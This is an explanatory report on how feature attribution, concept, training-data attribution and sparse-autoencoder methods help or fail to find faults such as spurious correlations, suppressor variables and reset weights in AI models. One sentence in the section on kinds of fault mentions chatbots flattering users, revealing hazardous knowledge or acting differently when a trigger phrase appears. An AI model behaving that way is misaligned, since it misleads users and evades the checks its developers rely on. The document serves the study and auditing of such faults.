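# Purpose-specific and general-purpose explanation methods for finding faults in AI models and training data

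## What counts as a fault, and what were explanation methods built to do?

Explanation methods produce information about why an AI model gives the outputs it does. Most began as purpose-specific tools, each built to answer one stated question, such as which words in a message pushed a filter towards "spam", or to detect one stated type of fault. Engineers and auditors would also like general-purpose methods, which would reveal many types of fault in a model or its training data, including faults nobody had thought to look for. How far existing methods can do this depends on what counts as a fault and what each method computes.

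### Models, training data and misleading averages

Most of the models in this literature are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects training data, which pairs inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs closely match those answers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. The inputs are features such as age and pre-existing conditions, the target is the outcome, and the trained model is a function $\hat{y} = f_\theta(x)$ with parameters $\theta$. The developer then tests the model on examples that were not in the training data and reports a score.

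That score is an average over cases, so good results on a large group of easy cases can hide poor results on a small group of hard ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that reads chest X-rays. For collapsed lungs, the model had an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the team scored the two groups separately, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who are untreated and whose lives may be at risk. The overall score mostly reflected the easier group because 80% of the collapsed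 lungs in the test set had a drain.

Researchers call such a subgroup a slice. A slice is harder to find when nobody has recorded the property that defines it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the metadata developers have.

The chest X-ray test set contained the cases that exposed the problem, but sometimes the test data share the defect of the training data, and then no breakdown of the score will help. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 0.98. The real articles all came from one newswire and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only the "subject" field scored a perfect 1.000, because the two classes had no subject labels in common. Removing that field, the newswire's name and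 the duplicate articles lowered a text classifier's score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, since house style still identified the source. On a separate collection of fact-checked political claims, the trained models ranked true and false items at close to chance, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Some of that drop may reflect the move from full articles to short claims, but the perfect score from metadata alone is strong evidence that the news collection is flawed.

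### Kinds of fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a model bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that causes incorrect predictions or error-causing associations. The paper sorts bugs by where the defect enters. Training data can contain wrong labels or misleading regularities. For example, if every bird in a photo collection appears against blue sky, the model can learn to associate sky with birds. A coding error can corrupt the model's parameters by resetting some of the weights to their starting values. Test inputs can also be at fault, when they differ in kind from the training data or were processed differently. The paper tests explanation methods against four such bugs, with uneven results.

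The blue sky is a spurious correlation, the type of fault that most of the literature covers. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical heuristics among the spurious features that models have exploited. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe a spurious signal as one that encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generated the data. A hospital's tag on a hand X-ray, for example, has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes domain expertise. It cannot be decided from the statistics alone, because the tag does predict the label within the dataset.

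The 2020 categories fit language models less well because they depend on a classifier having a right answer for every input, while a request to a chatbot usually has many acceptable answers. People more often complain about a chatbot's conduct, such as flattering the user, revealing hazardous knowledge, or behaving differently when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. These problems may still come from the training data, but they don't necessarily show up in an error rate, and someone has to decide that a behaviour is unwanted before anyone can count it. The definition has to cover both situations, so a fault here means a defect in a model, its training data or its inputs that causes wrong predictions or unwanted behaviour.

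### The families of explanation method

Developers have designed explanation methods for different users. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) distinguish explanations that justify a decision to the person it affects, such as a bank customer, from explanations that help an engineer question and debug a model. They also warn against looking for a single best method, because different methods explain slightly different things.

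Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this for one prediction at a time. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise (words, or patches of similar pixels), creates many variants with some of the parts missing, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to those outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where the first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ near the input $x$ and the second penalises complexity. LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts chosen. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches will explain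 the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

Other attribution methods compute their scores differently. SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the input. All these methods try to measure how much each part of a given input mattered to the output. Engineers now use the scores to look for spurious correlations and leaked information. Haufe and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used such methods while identifying a model's dependence on a watermark in its images.

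Concept methods work with properties that people can name. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and the method finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates those images from others. It then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class, such as "zebra". To find faults, the user chooses a property that should not matter, such as the hospital tag, and uses the result to see how far the output depends on it.

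Training-data attribution traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. Influence functions, a well-known technique, estimate how the model's error on one test input would change if a given training example had slightly more or less weight, without retraining the model. Sorting the training set by that estimate shows which examples influenced the prediction most. Researchers have used these estimates to look for wrong labels and for training examples that carry a spurious signal.

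A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change the model's output. In the standard example, a bank's model turns down a loan application, and the explanation is that a higher salary would have reversed the decision. Counterfactuals can also expose a fault, such as when changing only the applicant's sex reverses the decision. *UNMASK* (2026) applies the idea to text classifiers. It first screens each suspect cue on training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue usually accompanies. If the model predicts the cue's usual label on these examples significantly more often than when the cue is absent, *UNMASK* then tests the cue with counterfactuals.

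Researchers first trained sparse autoencoders directly on data such as images, and later used them to study the inside of language models, where a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Here the sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the language model's activations $x$ into a list of features $z$, only a few of which are active at once, and then computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from that list. One common version minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, which penalises both poor reconstruction and active features. People, or more often another language model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most; early labels included "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". The aim is to list the concepts a language model represents without naming them beforehand. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) proposes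 using such lists in audits to find concepts that bias a model's outputs.

### The wolf and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave an example that did much to raise hopes of finding faults this way. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice that it was bad. It was trained to tell wolves from huskies on just 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

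The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, of which two were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. After seeing these, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose to 25.

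The result is striking but narrow. Nearly half of the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, and both of the mistakes they were shown pointed to it. All the students answered the same questions before and after seeing the explanations, and there was no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without LIME. The students also never examined a classifier that worked properly, so the study cannot show how often explanations would have made them distrust a good model.

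The same paper also examined a fault that the researchers had not planted. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity reached 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in post headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on ordinary web pages about religion. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Online workers who compared the two classifiers' explanations were good at picking the one that would generalise better.

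### Who uses explanations for debugging

A survey in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how explanation methods are used in practice. The analysis covers the 34 of 43 respondents who had used these methods on already trained models. Debugging and model improvement was a goal for 18 of them (52.9%). Feature attribution was by far the most common family of methods, at 70.6%, compared with 8.8% for training-data attribution. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented.

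Fifteen of the 34 participants (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Almost a quarter had not checked whether explanations were correct at all, some because the explanations matched their expectations. Yet 44.1% felt the methods had helped significantly with their goals.

These numbers are small, and 70.6% of the respondents worked in academia. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. If so, the satisfaction figures are probably too high, and the share who could not check an explanation may be too low. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had found a real fault, so it provides evidence of demand for explanations and of people's habits in using them, but little evidence that they succeed in finding faults.

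### Two senses of "general"

LIME is general across models because it can explain "any classifier", in the words of its paper's title. A fault-finding method can be general in two other senses. It might cover many types of fault, such as wrong labels, damaged parameters and unwanted behaviour, or it might reveal a fault that nobody suspected.

A method can have one of these properties and lack the other. TCAV has wide coverage because it can test for any concept that a user can illustrate with examples, but it will not test for a concept the user never thought of. By contrast, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used simple clustering to find a difference in chest drains without specifying drains in advance. They grouped their chest X-rays by the model's internal representation of them and compared error rates between groups. Drains were visible in 84% of the collapsed lungs in the low-error group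 and 17% in the high-error group. But this kind of clustering finds only faults that show up as groups with unequal error rates, and it separated nothing useful on a set of bone and joint X-rays.

The second sense rests on the difference between confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) give the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis that, without her knowing, relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. If she suspected the tag, she could follow their advice for each family of methods: compute attributions on images that contain the tag, test the tag as a concept, or rank the training examples behind a prediction on a tagged image. Without that suspicion, she does not know which images to pick or which concept to define, and she may look through explanations of untagged images that give her no reason to worry.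 The wolf study included both situations, since 12 of the students already had snow in mind and at least 13 named it only after seeing the explanations.

Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders, between tasks where the concept is an input and tasks where it is an output. Autoencoders have performed poorly when the concept is an input, as when a user wants to detect a known topic in a text. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders have the advantage when the concept is an output. Their two main examples are finding which themes predict clicks on news headlines and describing the concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem. Neither example involves searching for faults,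 and using autoencoders for auditing remains a proposal.

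## Why does a high importance score not show that a model is faulty?

Suppose the engineer with the knee X-ray model does suspect the hospital tag, computes attributions on tagged images, and finds that the tag gets a high score. Haufe and colleagues argue that this score does not show that the model uses the tag to predict arthritis and needs fixing. Popular attribution methods also give high scores to features that have no statistical relationship with the target, and depending on such features can make a model more accurate.

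### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call these features suppressor variables. A suppressor alone contains no information about the target, but a model can use it to remove noise from a related feature that does. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age, even though age alone would predict the disease no better than chance. In image classification, lighting and weather can also be suppressors.

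They propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods, which they call the statistical association property. A method has the property if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates that the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $x_j$, $y$ is the target, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". If the scores are estimates, "non-zero" means significantly different from zero. A method that gives a suppressor a non-zero score does not have this property.

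### A worked example with two features

One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand. The target $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model sees two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, variances 0.8 and 0.5, and correlation 0.8, so their covariance is $0.8\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.506$. $X_2$ is a suppressor because its distribution does not depend on $Y$, but it is correlated with the noise in $X_1$.

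A classifier that uses only $X_1$ and predicts the sign of $X_1$ makes a mistake whenever $H_1$ shifts $X_1$ by more than 1 toward the wrong sign. The standard deviation of $H_1$ is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$, so the error rate is $\Phi(-1/0.894) \approx 0.13$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A classifier that uses only $X_2$ is wrong half the time.

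$X_2$ becomes useful alongside $X_1$ because it gives an estimate of $H_1$. The best linear estimate is the covariance divided by the variance of $H_2$, times $H_2$, which comes to $(0.506/0.5)H_2 \approx 1.012H_2$. Subtracting this from $X_1$ removes much of the noise:

$$X_1 - 1.012X_2 = Y + (H_1 - 1.012H_2)$$

The remaining noise has variance $0.8 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.288$ and standard deviation 0.537, so the error rate falls to $\Phi(-1/0.537) \approx 0.03$.

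Only the sign of the result matters, so multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes nothing. The usual convention is to make the squares of the weights add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{1 + 1.012^2} \approx 1.423$ gives

$$w \approx (0.70,\; -0.71)$$

No classifier can do better on this problem, yet the feature that is unrelated to the target has the larger weight in size.

For example, if $Y = +1$, $H_1 = -1.2$ and $H_2 = -1$, the classifier receives $X_1 = -0.2$ and $X_2 = -1$. The sign of $X_1$ alone gives the wrong answer, but the sign of the corrected value, $-0.2 + 1.012 = 0.812$, is right.

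How the two weights compare in size depends partly on the features' units. When both features are rescaled to the same standard deviation, the weight of $X_2$ is only about half that of $X_1$, though still far from zero. Considering only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because with other noise variances the raw weight of the suppressor $X_2$ can be more than twice that of the informative feature $X_1$.

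### Which methods score the suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what common explanation methods produce for this kind of problem. With the numbers above, their analysis gives the following results for $X_2$, where $x_2$ is its value in the case being explained.

| Method | What it computes | Result for $X_2$ |
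|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit change in the feature | −0.71 |
| LIME | Weight in a simple model fitted near the input | Roughly proportional to −0.71 |
| SHAP, assuming independent features | Average contribution of the feature's value | $-0.71x_2$ |
| SHAP, allowing for correlated features | The same, with averages that respect the correlations | Non-zero, and also depends on $X_1$ |
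| Integrated gradients | Gradients accumulated on a path from a reference input | Non-zero |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 0.51 |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of the feature | A line with slope −0.71 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Nearest input on the decision boundary | Changes $X_2$ as well as $X_1$ |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | 0 |
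| FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) | How much the average output varies with the feature | 0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation also assigns importance to the suppressor, because in a linear model its standard forms reduce to the weights. Common tests of faithfulness have the same problem. They count a high score for $X_2$ as correct because removing $X_2$ makes the classifier less accurate. The effect also occurs with more than two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already tested many popular methods on larger artificial problems and found that they performed poorly when suppressors were present.

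The Pattern method avoids the problem by measuring how each feature varies with the model's output over the training data. For $X_2$ the covariance is $0.70 \times 0.506 - 0.71 \times 0.5$, which would be exactly zero without rounding. The classifier has subtracted everything that $X_2$ could predict, so its output doesn't vary with $X_2$. For $X_1$ the covariance is about 0.91. Wilming and colleagues say Pattern and FIRM do well because they use the correlations in the training data, whereas many other methods use only the model. Newer versions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the idea to non-linear models. According to Haufe and colleagues, both methods have the statistical association property under stated conditions and have done better than other methods on non-linear benchmarks.

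A feature can also be independent of the target on its own but necessary in combination with another feature. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when two equally common yes/no features match. Neither feature alone is associated with the answer, so a method with the statistical association property must score both at zero, even though no model could solve the task without them. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that non-linear problems need further work. This gap matters for finding faults because a fault may appear only when two conditions occur together.

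### What this means for a hospital tag or a protected attribute

At least two situations could produce the high score the engineer got for the hospital tag. One hospital may treat sicker patients, in which case the tag predicts arthritis in the training data and the model has learned a spurious correlation. Or the two hospitals may have equally sick patients but different X-ray machines, one of which makes bones look denser. The tag would then be a suppressor that lets the model correct for the machine.

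If the engineer already suspects the tag, she can easily get part of the answer without an explanation method by counting how often arthritis occurs with each tag. If the rates are the same, the tag by itself does not predict the disease. If they differ, she still has to find out why.

Protected attributes such as sex and race raise the same difficulty. Suppose a hiring test underrates women by five points for reasons unrelated to job performance. The most accurate model would add the five points back, which would require knowing each applicant's sex. An attribution method would give sex a non-zero score, and an auditor might take this as evidence of discrimination against women. Yet removing sex from the inputs would make the predictions for women worse. Haufe and colleagues point out more generally that a model may extract a signal related to a protected attribute to remove it from the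 output.

Whether such a model is acceptable depends on the rule the auditor enforces. A rule against any use of an applicant's sex would prohibit it, but a rule requiring equal predictions for equally able applicants would not, even though the attribution score is the same under both rules.

### A description of the model or of the world

One reply to Haufe and colleagues is that an attribution method describes the model, and the model does depend on $X_2$. Increasing $X_2$ by one while holding $X_1$ fixed lowers the output by 0.71. On this view, the non-zero score is correct and a score of zero would be misleading. Oh and Jin (2026) similarly hold, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that a faithful explanation describes what the model computes and that a claim about the world requires separate support.

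Both claims can be true because they concern different properties of a feature. In the worked example, $X_2$ should get a non-zero score if the score measures whether the output changes when only that input changes, and zero if it measures whether the feature is informative about the target. No method can always satisfy both requirements. Sensitivity, a well-known attribution axiom, requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever changing that feature alone changes the prediction. For the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), this axiom requires a non-zero score for $X_2$, while the statistical association property requires zero.

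Even "changing a feature" is ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues give a second example in which $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ again independent of $Y$. The best model adds the two features and recovers $Y$ exactly. Editing $X_2$ in the input while leaving $X_1$ alone changes the output, but when $X_2$ changes in the world, $X_1$ changes with it and the output stays the same. This makes it hard to say whether the model "uses" $X_2$.

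To find faults, an engineer first needs to know what the model's output depends on, because a misleading regularity in the training data does no harm if the model ignores it. Dependence on a suppressor can be harmful too. Suppose the noise correlation in the worked example is 0.8 in the training data but zero where the model is deployed. Subtracting $1.012X_2$ then adds noise instead of removing it, and the remaining variance rises from 0.288 to $0.8 + 1.012^2 \times 0.5 \approx 1.31$. The error rate rises from 3% to about 19%, which is worse than the 13% of the classifier that ignores $X_2$. Pattern scores computed on the training data would not reveal this dependence, because they give $X_2$ a score of zero, but a gradient would.

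But the gradient would be the same whether or not the correlation was going to last. The score describes the model, and diagnosing a fault also requires knowing how the feature relates to the target and whether that relationship will hold elsewhere. Haufe and colleagues are right that the score does not contain this information. But their argument goes too far if it is taken to mean that a method must have the statistical association property to be of any use in debugging, since a method without it can still point to a dependence worth investigating. The property would not be enough to diagnose a fault either. A hospital tag that coincides with the diagnosis is associated with the target in the training data, so a method that has the property can still score the tag highly.

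### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the worked example the scores do describe the model, because the model is linear and most of them are simply its weights. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that this can break down in more flexible models. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data:

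$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves as one feature varies within a small range around $x$. The user might want to tell a model that ignores the feature from one whose output rises with it. Two assumptions are needed. The feature must be able to vary continuously around $x$, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models with either behaviour inside the range and simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, every test based only on the attribution scores satisfies

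$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the lowest probability that the test detects a dependence on the feature, across all models that have one. Specificity is the lowest probability that the test correctly finds no dependence, across all models that ignore the feature. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

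With a single feature, a complete method must give the score $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $x$ is the input the user asked about and the expectation is the model's average output over the baseline. Changing the model far from $x$ changes this average, and a large enough change can give the score any value without affecting the model's behavior around $x$. A model that is flat around $x$ can therefore have the same score as one that rises steeply there.

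This is a worst-case result and might not apply to trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it varied unusually strongly. Using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict these changes was close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

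The image results are limited evidence against using heat maps to find faults, because each "feature" was a single pixel. A hospital tag covers hundreds of pixels, and the experiments don't show how often a heat map would fail to highlight a visible tag. The theorem also extends to groups of features, however, so there is no guarantee for tags either.

Nor does the theorem rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. All the methods they studied recover a linear model exactly, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model many times on altered inputs. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, $n$ random queries across a range of width $\delta$ detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output with probability of at least

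$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. The user also has to say which features to alter, so the approach suits an engineer with a suspicion better than one without.

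Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, obtained a similar result for more types of explanation. They call an explanation informative only if it narrows the models that could have produced a prediction to a less complex set, as measured by how well functions from the set can fit random noise. Counterfactuals and gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. These explanations become informative if the user knows, for example, a limit on how fast the model's output can change or on the depth of the tree. An explanation can also be made informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. The result applies to a single explanation at a single point, so it leaves open what an engineer could learn from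 hundreds of them.

### No free lunch

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed why no method can be best for every purpose. They proved that eight popular methods, including LIME, a common version of SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a simple linear model $g$ to the real model $f$ over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they define the neighbourhood and how they measure the error of the fit. For instance, LIME's neighbourhood consists of inputs with parts removed, while SmoothGrad's consists of inputs with a little random noise added.

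Their "no free lunch" theorem starts with an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood. There is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models and $\ell$ is the error at $x$. This is the worst-case error that even the best simple model would make over all inputs. The theorem assumes very little, only that the error measure is zero exactly when the two models agree. For example, the slope of $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ is 2, which correctly indicates that the output rises there, but at $x = -1$ the output falls as $x$ increases.

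The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may contain inputs that nobody cares about. If $f$ is one of the simple models, then $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 0$ and one explanation can be right everywhere. Once the user has chosen a neighbourhood and an error measure, there is a definite best explanation. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were simple enough. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a hospital tag disappears should use a method that removes parts of the image, because even an accurate gradient describes only very small changes in brightness.

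### Judging a dependence against outside knowledge

Even a method that overcame all these problems and described the model perfectly would not identify which of the model's dependencies were faults. Oh and Jin illustrate this with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that show which side of the body is left or right. To check, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, and the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

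The explanations were accurate here, and they helped by pointing to the markers, but they presented the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung. The researchers could tell the two apart because they knew where the images had come from and what radiologists look for, which is the kind of domain expertise that Adebayo and colleagues had in mind. They did not need to know much, since anyone who knows what the markers are for can see that they are not a symptom.

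Other cases are harder. Oh and Jin suggest that a model might rely on how patients are positioned for the X-ray. If sick patients were positioned differently at every hospital where anyone could test the model, a network that relied on positioning would make the same predictions as one that relied on signs of disease, so testing at more hospitals would not separate them. An investigator would have to edit signs of disease into an image without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions every patient in the same way. Either approach requires already knowing what the disease looks like or where its link with positioning breaks down.

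## Do methods that reveal one type of fault reveal others?

Outside knowledge helps an engineer only if the fault shows up in the explanation, and a method that shows one type of fault may hide another. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues ran 15 feature attribution methods on image classifiers with four planted faults: a spurious background, wrong training labels, weights reset to random values, and test images unlike the training images.

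Seven of the methods were gradients or variants of them, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Two others were LIME and SHAP. The other six modify backpropagation, the procedure that carries gradients backwards through a network. They include guided backpropagation and forms of layer-wise relevance propagation.

### A spurious background

The main classifier was a small network that told birds from dogs with 94% accuracy after training on 8,600 photographs. To plant the spurious correlation, the team pasted every bird onto a picture of sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained the network again. Given pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, the new model gave the matching label 97% of the time, which showed it had learned the backgrounds.

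The team then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare each method's heat maps with two masks that represented the right answer. SSIM compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The ideal mask put all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. To make the relaxed mask, the team took the map that the same method produced for the background alone and blanked out the animal's area. Against this mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Random noise scored almost zero.

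Adebayo and colleagues were probably right to conclude that the methods could identify the background fault. But VarGrad, one of the two variants that did badly against the ideal mask (0.075), scored highest against the relaxed one (0.98). Because the relaxed mask comes from the method under test, a high score mostly means that adding the animal barely changed the map. Random noise is also easy to beat, and maps from the model trained on ordinary backgrounds would have been a harder comparison and more useful for judging false alarms.

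### Wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

For the second fault, the team flipped 10% of the training labels, which left the model with 88% accuracy on test images. For training images with flipped labels, they compared this model's maps with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so the maps barely separated right labels from wrong ones.

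This is to be expected, because a heat map shows where the evidence is, and a dog mislabelled "bird" is still in the same part of the photograph. In a published review of the paper, a NeurIPS reviewer suggested that engineers who want to find out why a model misclassifies an example should use attribution to explain the model's error on that example rather than its output. The experiments did not include this.

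To test unfamiliar inputs, the team gave small pictures of clothing to a model trained on clothing and to three others, trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With the plain gradient, the maps from the clothing and digit models had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. Most methods gave similar results, although guided backpropagation had a rank correlation of 0.51. Someone looking at the gradient maps could therefore see a plausible outline of a shirt from a model that had never been trained on shirts. An engineer would need a second, suitable model to notice that the rankings differ.

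One reviewer asked what to conclude when two maps look alike but rank the pixels differently, and which class the maps were supposed to explain, since a digit classifier has no class for shirts. These questions make this result the hardest of the four to interpret.

### Why some methods miss reset weights

In the fourth test, the team took VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and reset its weights to random values one layer at a time, starting at the top with the output layer. Resetting the upper layers hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, although it made the model's predictions useless.

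Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight-resetting test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argued that a method cannot help to debug a model if its maps don't depend on what the model has learned. In a second check, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

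The results for integrated gradients depended on how the team compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately when the team kept the signs of the scores. The team also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like some of these heat maps, so a map that traces an object neatly may only be showing its edges.

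Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained mathematically why many modified back-propagation methods ignore the upper layers. Several of these methods pass only positive relevance from each layer to the one below:

$$r_l = Z_l^+ r_{l+1}$$

Here $r_l$ lists the relevance of the units in layer $l$, and $Z_l^+$ is a matrix with no negative entries. The final map is the product of all these matrices, multiplied by a vector $v$ that selects the class to explain. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying this by any $v$ gives

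$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

which is always the same vector $c$ times a number. The choice of class can change the scale of the map but not its pattern.

This can happen within a few layers. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit receives 60% of the relevance of its counterpart in the layer above and 40% of the relevance of the other unit. If all the relevance starts on the output for "cat", it becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. Starting from "dog" gives the same pairs in reverse order, so after three layers the two explanations are almost identical. In VGG-16, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation produced nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

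DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between an input and a reference input, was the only modified back-propagation method that avoided the problem in tests by Sixt and colleagues. Its rules let positive and negative relevance mix, and when the researchers removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. The 2021 study *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* also found that DeepLIFT and methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights.

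PatternAttribution estimates the signal in each layer with the same kind of covariance that lets the Pattern method give suppressor variables a score of zero, but a design that helps with one problem can be useless for another.

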